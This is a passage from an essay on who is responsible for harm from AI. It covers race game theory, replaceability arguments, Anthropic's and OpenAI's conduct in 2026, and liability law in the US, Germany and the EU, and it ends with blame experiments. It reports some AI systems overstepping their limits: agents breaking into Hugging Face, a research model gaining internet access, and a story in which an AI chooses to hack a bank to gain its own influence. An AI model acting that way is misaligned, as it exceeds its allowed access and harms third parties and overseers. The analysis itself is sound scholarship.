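The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a catastrophe would hurt the follower just as much as the leader. A player wants to lead when L is greater than F, and the term disappears when we subtract one from the other. Leading is then better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

and D has no effect on the decision.

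Suppose that building the system costs $70 billion, it has a 70% chance of working as intended, a catastrophe would cost each player $2.1 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. Leading is better than following once the prize is worth more than $100 billion, but the leader can expect a net gain only if the prize is worth more than $1 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region".

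| | Catastrophe costs each player $2.1 trillion | Catastrophe costs each player $4.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of leading | −$350 billion | −$980 billion |
| Expected result of following | −$630 billion | −$1,260 billion |
| Advantage of leading | $280 billion | $280 billion |

Both players would be better off if neither deployed, yet each would still rather lead than follow. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe doesn't change that preference. It only widens the suicide region, raising its upper end from $1 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

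The race gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the advantage of leading, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the company's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of success. In this example, a company that gives itself an 80% chance and its rival 70% would gain a premium of $210 billion. It would want to deploy first even if the product were worth nothing, and would be more eager to do so the more it feared a catastrophe. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving fast in roughly this way.

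### How much depends on the assumptions

Tan assumes two identical players who care only about expected value and are already near the end of the race. In this model, the loser gets almost nothing, and if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster.

The last assumption is the most important. If A's restraint gave B time for more safety research, B's system might have an 80% chance of working, compared with 70% for A's rushed one. The premium would then count against leading. If a catastrophe cost $2.1 trillion, A would still race, but with an advantage of only $70 billion. If it cost $4.2 trillion, A would hold back, so fear of a larger disaster would deter it after all.

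The assumption that the winner takes everything is more plausible for countries, which might fear domination by a rival, than for companies. Second place has been lucrative for companies so far. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion and Anthropic's at more than $11.5 billion. If the loser in the example kept 35% of the prize, the value at which leading becomes attractive would rise from $100 billion to about $333 billion.

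Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is worth less than its supporters think, whether one developer races or both do. They say a race between two developers increases several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and a war to stop the other side from winning. It also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They therefore lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leading model or sabotage the project.

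| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A no longer gains by racing if B holds back, so an agreement to hold back could last. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, so the two developers now mainly need a reason to trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to illustrate their argument, so the table can't prove it.

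They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, but reply that no rival is certain to, and that racing can persuade a hesitant rival that it must race too. In 2025 they denied that countries were yet in a real race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models. It would be harder to deny now that the leading companies are in one. Fortune reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, saying that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety.

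A study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan disagrees, partly because this finding describes players who have yet to decide whether to race. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, each player expects the other to accelerate. Developers therefore have a better chance of reaching an agreement if they try early, and those who let the opportunity pass are partly responsible for the pressure they later complain about.

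### An excuse or a justification?

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin contrasted excuses with justifications. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an action but denies that it was wrong. "We had no choice" is an excuse, while "the world is safer because we took part" is a justification. Developers often say both, but each claim needs different evidence.

As an excuse, competition resembles duress. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint isn't to blame, since nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. An AI company facing competition usually risks losing customers, investors and perhaps its independence. Those are serious losses, but we don't excuse a haulage firm that sends out lorries with bad brakes because its competitors do. The prisoner's dilemma explains why the firm is tempted, but the firm still chooses to send out the lorries.

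Duress is also a weaker excuse for people who put themselves in the situation. A driver who enters a street race can't excuse his speed by saying the other drivers were going fast. The founders of an AI company usually know they are entering a competitive industry, so they can bear some of the blame for what they do under pressure because they chose to enter it. A junior employee who joined later has a better claim to the excuse, and a government that reasonably fears an attack might too.

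### If we don't build it, someone else will

According to the replaceability argument, an agent does no wrong, or less wrong, if someone else would have done the same thing anyway. AI developers can add that their replacement would be more dangerous, which turns the argument into a justification.

A careless developer working alone brings a 30% risk of catastrophe. A more careful firm is thinking of competing with it. The careful firm would win half the time, and its own system would carry a risk of 15%. If its rival didn't change, the total risk would be

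0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%.

The careful firm's entry would therefore lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points, which is an enormous benefit if a catastrophe would kill millions of people. But the rival may hurry once it has a competitor. If its own risk rises to 45%, the total is

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% = 30%,

and the careful firm has achieved nothing. Above 45%, it makes the world more dangerous by entering.

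That break-even point falls if the careful firm is less likely to win or has to cut corners to keep up.

| Careful firm's chance of winning | Risk from its own system | Rival's risk at which entry breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 15% | 35% |
| 10% | 15% | about 32% |

A firm with a one-in-ten chance of winning would have to be almost sure it wasn't making its rival hurry. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the people estimating them are the ones who want to start the company. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so these people may sincerely overrate their own caution.

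The calculation also assumes that the rival will go ahead if the careful firm stays out. Suppose the firm could instead use its money and reputation to campaign against the project, with a 20% chance of getting governments to stop it. The risk without entry would then be 24%, and entry would break even if the rival's risk rose to only 33%. The calculation ignores timing as well. A competitor might bring powerful AI three years closer, and everyone would then lose three years of safety research, even if each system were no more dangerous when it arrived.

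### Making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a lunch of a hundred beans. If each bandit stole one person's lunch, he would obviously harm that person. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has done no harm, though all the villagers are hungry. Glover concluded that we have to count tiny harms as fractions of a larger one.

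That deals with an investor who says her money was too small a part of the total to matter, but not with a developer whose rival would have caused the whole harm anyway. Glover thought that people who judge actions by their results have to take the developer's defence seriously, but should look carefully at the side effects. Refusing to take part may encourage others to refuse, while taking part may draw others in, for example if a respected AI company reassures investors that the industry is safe and trains engineers who then leave for its competitors.

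Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the victims wouldn't have been harmed. If either of two equally dangerous developers would have caused a disaster without the other, only both of them acting differently would have prevented it, so they do the harm together. A developer therefore isn't excused because its rival would have done the same, though the rival is also at fault.

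The careful firm in the example has a better defence, because it claims to make the outcome better. Parfit's argument about groups doesn't refute that claim, but another of his examples shows that developers have to use replaceability consistently. Four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, but somebody else is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself. Parfit thinks I should save the ten, because the miners will survive without me. Similarly, a company that discounts the harm it does because a rival would have done it anyway must also discount the diseases it cures if a rival would have cured them.

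### George the chemist

Even an accurate calculation would leave out who does the harm. Bernard Williams made this point in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the example of George, an unemployed chemist with young children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research. The colleague isn't happy about it either, but points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such doubts and will pursue the work with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as just one more item in a calculation.

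Critics can answer that George is protecting his conscience while leaving the people whom the weapons might kill at greater risk. That would be a strong objection if his refusal made a terrible attack much more likely. In the example, though, the benefit of accepting depends on George working more slowly than his replacement would. A careful AI company can't do the same, because it has to build models about as powerful as its rivals' to keep its influence. Its position is closer to George's if he took the job and could keep it only by being the best weapons chemist in the laboratory.

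Even if the company is right to compete, it still has to take care, just as an ambulance driver who is right to go through a red light must still look for pedestrians. It may also owe something for harm that it was justified in risking. Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but should still pay for the furniture. If the careful company wins and its system causes a disaster, it isn't enough to tell the victims that the disaster would have been more likely if the company hadn't competed, because they bore a risk that it chose to take.

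### Anthropic's description of its own position

Anthropic has made this justification unusually explicit. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, calls Anthropic's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the forefront than to leave the field to others. It also concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and says that Anthropic's efforts reflect a "nonideal environment" of competition, limited time and immature science. It adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

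The last sentence gives up the excuse of duress but keeps the justification, which is more honest than claiming to have had no choice. But the justification depends on powerful AI coming regardless, and a leading developer helps to make that true. Askell and Carlsmith also say that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission, so the company has a financial reason to believe that the world needs it to compete. A company's claim to take full responsibility means something only if it also accepts outside scrutiny, pays for the harm it causes and changes course when the bet goes badly.

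On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the next day, raising more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace, who wrote a standard account of exemption from moral responsibility. They also include people known for wanting AI to develop faster, so the signatories can't all object to Anthropic for the same reasons.

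The charge that Anthropic builds what it warns against isn't decisive, because the company can reply with its calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The charge that it weakened its pledges is harder to answer, since in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She thinks it had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the ordinary harms of today's models.

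Anthropic could defend the change with the replaceability argument, since stopping alone might hand the lead to a more careless rival. But competition was the most predictable obstacle to keeping a promise like this. Someone who promises not to drink at parties can't use a party as the reason for breaking the promise. The change also weakens the bet. In the worked example, the careful firm does good because its own risk is 15% instead of 30%, partly because of restraints such as a promise to pause. If it drops these restraints one by one to keep up until its risk reaches 30%, it no longer makes the world safer by taking part.

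### Can a company stop alone?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some evidence about whether competition is an excuse. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra's cyber abilities as reasons. Liu reports that investors were disappointed at the time because OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

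The following month's pause covered more activities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

A company under commercial pressure can therefore stop for days or weeks, and a developer that says it can't do even that needs to explain why OpenAI could. Stopping for a year would harm a company far more than stopping for eleven days, because it might lose its best researchers and its investors while its rivals carried on. A company that says "We can't stop" then means either that stopping would harm it too much, which is a fairly weak excuse, or that stopping would achieve too little, which is a justification whose strength depends on what its rivals would do.

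Outsiders also cannot easily tell why a laboratory has paused. Some of the online commenters Liu quotes suspected that a laboratory could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A rival with the same suspicion would have little reason to slow down in return.

Tan predicted that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race unless it changed what the players stood to gain or lose. The summer's incidents were a small test of this. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. A day later, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described. Tan's model gives no reason to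 expect such a response.

Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list foreign and domestic competition, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles, and note that the companies' proposals depend on acting together. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake, but admitted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. By October, Altman was taking employees through three proposals for slowing down, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would find it hard to get every leading developer to agree on one. The warning shots changed what the companies said and briefly what OpenAI did, but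 they haven't yet changed the incentives to get ahead.

### What a developer under pressure still owes

Even if stopping alone would achieve nothing, a developer can do other things that require much less sacrifice, such as being candid. The argument for competing depends on how dangerous its own models are, how likely it is to win and how its rivals react to it. The developer knows more than anyone else about the danger of its own models. If it wants the public to accept that its risk is 15% and not 30%, it owes them the evidence, including test results that make it look bad.

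Openness about progress can ease or increase the pressure to rush. Tan argues that developers hurry partly because they don't know how close their rivals are, so reliable inspections would let a developer with a big lead slow down. But a developer that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. Companies should therefore publish safety problems freely, but it may be better to share exact details of their progress with inspectors instead.

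A developer that blames the race for its conduct should also support binding rules to end it. A haulage firm that says it can't afford good brakes while its competitors use bad ones has no decent reason to oppose brake inspections for everybody. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", but gives no details. A fair test is whether a company supports a rule that would take away its own lead.

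Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the rewards unchanged, and proposes two measures that would change them. The first would require a developer to deposit money in advance and lose it if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. In the example, it would take a deposit of $4.2 trillion, twice what a catastrophe would cost each player, to deter a reckless launch completely. Tan accepts that no company could pay that much, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. The second measure is an agreement between developers to share the winnings. In the example, neither player would have a reason to deploy too early once the loser's share reached about 47% of the prize.

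Finally, a developer should be ready to stop if its rivals do, and should say so on terms they can accept. It could publish which kinds of training it would halt, which rivals would have to join and what inspections it would allow. The promise requires nothing of the developer unless the others agree, and if they do, everyone slows down, as the developer says it would prefer. A company that refuses such an offer casts doubt on that claim.

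Above a certain level of risk, the careful firm should also stop even if no other firm does. If its presence has already pushed its rival's risk from 30% to 35%, it makes the world safer only while its own risk is below 25%. A developer that relies on the replaceability argument should be able to say what its limit is and what evidence would convince it that it had reached that limit.

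## How law and companies have assigned responsibility so far

A developer that keeps going past a limit it set for itself may deserve blame, but the people it harms also need compensation. Courts can order this, and for some kinds of harm they can do so without finding that anyone behaved badly. The law can therefore compensate victims even when no one may be morally to blame. If Matthias is right, it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer when its learning lifts strand the executive. It could still be fair to make the manufacturer pay, because it earns money from the lifts and can include the cost of compensation in their price.

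### Negligence, products and employees

In most countries the basic rule is negligence. California law, according to an analysis for the state's legislature, holds people responsible for injuries they cause on purpose or through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The rule resembles the view that developers are to blame for what they should have known. It is closer to Sher's view than to Rosen's, because a court compares the defendant with a reasonably careful person, sometimes using the Hand formula, and doesn't have to find that anyone knew they were doing wrong. But if everybody took reasonable care, nobody has to pay, so negligence doesn't close Matthias's responsibility gap.

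Manufacturers are usually strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, which means they must pay whether or not they were at fault. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, explain this mainly by manufacturers' ability to prevent the harm, and partly by their profit from the product. The closest moral view is Kiener's strict answerability, though Kiener's lorry driver owes the parents an explanation, while the manufacturer owes money. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, which can be hard with AI. In an example from Custers and colleagues, an autonomous drone lands to avoid hitting a passenger plane and may damage whatever is underneath, even though it has done exactly what its designers wanted.

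An employer's duty to pay for harm its workers carelessly cause resembles Porter's view of delegation. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants courts to treat AI agents similarly, as agents of whoever deploys them. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that a company would have a reason to replace its human writers with AI if it were liable for their mistakes but not for the AI's. The analogy needs adjusting because an employer normally pays only if the worker did something wrong, and AI systems have no legal duties to breach. Courts could instead ask whether a careful human would have done what the system did.

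Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, but the airline refused to honour it on the grounds that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia sided with the passenger. It found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not treat the chatbot as an employee.

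AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't own property, sue or be sued as companies can. The hospital's patients therefore couldn't sue Mythos 5, whatever it deserves morally. Custers and colleagues recount that a committee of the European Parliament suggested giving AI systems legal personhood one day, but the European Commission never took up the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI systems this status.

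Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to dogs, foxes and wolves. As Farrar (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone accountable owns them. New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a Pomeranian. A system that drives a car is a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but has an owner who can pay. Harmless models that thousands of people copy and modify are foxes. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves, which medieval England set out to eliminate.

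Farrar presents the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as an early version of a wolf, but they were more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI owned them and was easy to find. An old English rule, which survives in many American states, makes a dog's owner strictly liable once they know it is inclined to bite. By that standard, developers have had enough warning about their agents since the summer of 2026.

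### Sharing a loss of $100,000

Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant because of a biased screening model. She loses $100,000, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. If each pays in proportion to its fault, she collects $60,000 from the developer and $40,000 from the employer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from either of them, and whichever one pays can recover the other's share. The two rules give the same result unless one party can't pay.

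| | Employer finally pays | Applicant's uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fault, developer solvent | $40,000 | None |
| Relative fault, developer bankrupt | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, developer solvent | $40,000 | None |
| Joint and several liability, developer bankrupt | $100,000 | None |

Relative fault divides responsibility among wrongdoers, which Zimmerman said we shouldn't do, while joint and several liability fits his view that each wrongdoer can be fully responsible. In practice, the rules differ in who bears the risk that the developer goes bankrupt. It seems fairer for a partly guilty employer to bear it than for an innocent applicant. This is less obvious if the employer was only 5% at fault, because it would then pay twenty times its share, and applicants would have a reason to sue whoever was richest.

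### Colorado and California

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), if an automated system materially influenced a decision that breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. The developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. The act doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what other law already allows.

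A developer with more bargaining power might try to use its contract to make the deployer pay the developer's share, which is $60,000 in the example. The act voids such clauses where the deployer used the system as intended, though both companies can still buy insurance.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier act's requirements to assess a system's impact and maintain a framework for managing its risks. But when a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision in plain language and explain the system's role in it within thirty days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this duty, and must usually give the company sixty days to fix a violation first.

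California's rule is broader. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that other people were at fault. Matthias's lift manufacturer therefore couldn't plead that the lifts had acted by themselves. It could still plead that nobody could have predicted the wait, which is nearly the same defence in a negligence case and rests on the main premise of Matthias's argument.

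### Deaths linked to chatbots

The California rule began as a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. She said AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide in several cases (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Bereaved parents have taken such cases to court.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including one that the app was a defective product. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and those of several other families, so no jury decided whether anyone was at fault.

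The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused the chatbot in breach of its terms. California's statute allows defendants to argue, as OpenAI did, that they did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault. That defence is morally weak if the company could expect distressed teenagers to use the product.

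### The European Union's two directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts have to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A lift manufacturer, for example, couldn't escape liability merely because its lifts had changed their own behaviour.

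The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them, which is the opposite of Colorado's approach.

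However, the manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. A company can therefore still avoid liability for some unpredictable defects, but its own failure to look is no defence if science could have revealed the problem.

The directive can make a company liable even when it is not to blame. If the poisoned hospital were in France and the malicious code arrived in 2028, the volunteer maintainer would owe nothing under the directive, which excludes free open-source software supplied outside commerce. The company that had built the free package into its pharmacy system might have to pay for all the injuries, though it played no part in the test and may have been as careful as its competitors. A claim against Anthropic would be harder, because the directive concerns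 products on the market and the model was being tested with its filters off.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims that depend on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Without it, a business whose network was damaged by an AI agent, or an applicant rejected by a biased model, depends mostly on national law.

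Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules after the summer's incidents, some of which happened during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the EU's AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information from developers and fine them, and it has reportedly questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These powers may make developers more careful, but fines don't compensate the people they have hurt.

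### Google's search summaries

German judges have applied much older law to AI. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich considered what Google had told people about a local publisher. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary above the results then began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices, including luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The summary had confused the publisher with other businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

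The publisher complained in early February. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and directed the publisher to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and users could check the links. The court answered that the summary was Google's own statement, because it drew conclusions in its own words and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. It added that a person doesn't escape liability for a false statement just because readers could find out that it is false.

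The judges also argued that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have no one to sue when a claim took some work to prove false. It couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. The lack of anyone else to sue would be a poor reason to blame someone, but it is a better reason for this order, which didn't require a finding of fault. The court could impose a forward-looking duty on Google to stop without deciding whether anyone there had been careless. A claim for damages under the same part of German law would normally require fault.

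Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that German courts are converging, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar results under different laws. He concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output. That conclusion is too strong to draw from an interim order by a lower court. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would challenge the order, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares two German decisions on AI answers and finds that the courts took different approaches.

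The outcome matters a great deal because there are so many errors. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that five trillion searches a year would therefore produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The true figure is lower if some searches produce no summary, and most errors hurt nobody, but lawsuits over even a tiny fraction of them would occupy many courts.

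### Strict liability for extreme risks

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is concerned with harm so great that no developer could repair it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as they already do with people who use explosives. In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped. But nobody knows which precautions would make the most capable models safe, so a developer could take all the known ones, release a model that was still very dangerous, and owe nothing for the harm it caused. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm, which would give it a reason to do more research or delay the release.

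Weil proposes charging developers for a catastrophe in advance, through extra damages when a smaller accident gives warning of it, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself and there might be no courts left to make it pay. Suppose a release brings a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $50 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would face a 1 in 100 chance of paying that amount, so its expected extra payment would also be $100 million.

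This is ingenious, but it works only if warning incidents tend to come before catastrophes and courts can recognise them. A judge would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and if it were really 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the right sum would be $100 billion rather than $10 billion. Few developers could pay even $10 billion, so Weil also wants to require them to buy insurance. Insurers would have the same trouble estimating the risk, though their own money would be at stake. American courts also usually reserve such punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer that had to pay them would look like a wrongdoer when it was really paying for the danger it had imposed on others.

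Others object that strict liability would deter useful work. Custers and colleagues propose a milder rule, under which everyone involved would be liable unless they could prove that they had no duty of care, but they accept that even this might discourage innovation. For example, a medical model might bring patients $1 billion of benefits, earn its developer $100 million and unavoidably cause $150 million of injuries. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $50 million by releasing it, so patients might never get it. The developer could charge more, or the public could pay for the injuries through a fund, as the United States does for many vaccines.

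The medical model is a good reason not to impose strict liability on all AI. It is a weaker objection to a rule limited to extreme risks, where the possible harm to strangers may be far larger than any benefit the developer doesn't profit from.

### How companies respond without a court order

Companies can also answer for harm voluntarily. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm and near misses involving AI, to study how companies do so. In March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents. Its editors had labelled 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses, a label meant for public acknowledgements by the developer or deployer, but only five of the 163 fitted that description.

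Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another company issued an official response after its security robot collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from what had happened but didn't say what they had learned or would change.

Other companies spoke only when journalists or regulators asked, and often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher blamed an outside supplier. A tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer responded that customers could adjust the tool.

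Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who is responsible doesn't make a response more likely, but the comparison behind this is misleading. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with responses. An unknown developer can't respond, so the reports in this second group record what victims, schools and politicians did, for example after fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school.

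The database recorded company responses to seven incidents in which a system harmed users and the same company had developed and deployed it. In three of these, authorities used existing trading, data or similar laws. In most of the others, the company issued a brief statement or temporarily disabled a feature. Who suffered the harm may also matter. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay insulted users, but opened an investigation within a month when the harm was to an organisation. Richards and colleagues found no responses from developers in cases where other businesses had deployed large companies' language models.

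The numbers are very small, and the database depends on English-language news that a handful of people submit, so we can't infer from them how companies usually behave. Still, they make the long accounts that Anthropic and AISI published after July look unusual. They are also some evidence that Kiener's duty to answer won't achieve much unless somebody can enforce it.

### What a legal judgment says about blame

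A judgment is evidence of blame only if the court had to find fault. A finding of recklessness is strong evidence, because the court has heard both sides. A finding of negligence is weaker, because it shows that a company fell below a reasonable standard, but perhaps not which employees did or whether they could have done better. We could not tell from the French patients' claim against the maker of the pharmacy system whether anyone at the company deserved blame.

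A company that escapes legal liability may still be morally responsible. The case may have ended because the victim ran out of money or settled, or the law may not cover that kind of harm. Colorado's rule, for example, can spare a developer from liability when an employer uses its model in a way the contract forbids. It can do so even if the developer knew that many customers were doing this, though most people would still think the developer should have said something.

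The law can also change what people are to blame for. At present, a Colorado developer that doesn't disclose its hiring model's weaknesses might claim that nobody had made clear whose job that was. From January 2027, the state will require developers to tell deployers about known limitations and risks, which will make that excuse much weaker.

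## Whom people blame in experiments

American juries decide many negligence cases, so how ordinary people assign blame can affect who pays. Their judgements also matter to philosophers who follow Strawson in tying responsibility to our practices of blaming each other. Psychologists study these judgements by giving people short invented stories and asking them to rate how much everyone involved is to blame.

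### An AI robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, built five studies around one story. A user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself that hacking is the best way and breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Adults in Britain and the United States rated Henry's blame and the AI's online, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 and Henry 45.

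The second study divided about 160 people into three groups, which read versions that differed in how much the AI decided for itself.

| AI agency | What Henry did | What the AI decided | Mean blame for the AI | Mean blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Told it to make money by hacking the bank | Only how to carry out the hack | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | Told it to make money quickly | To hack the bank | 73.7 | 49.7 |
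| High | Told it about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign | To seek money for its own influence, and to hack the bank | 73.2 | 49.4 |

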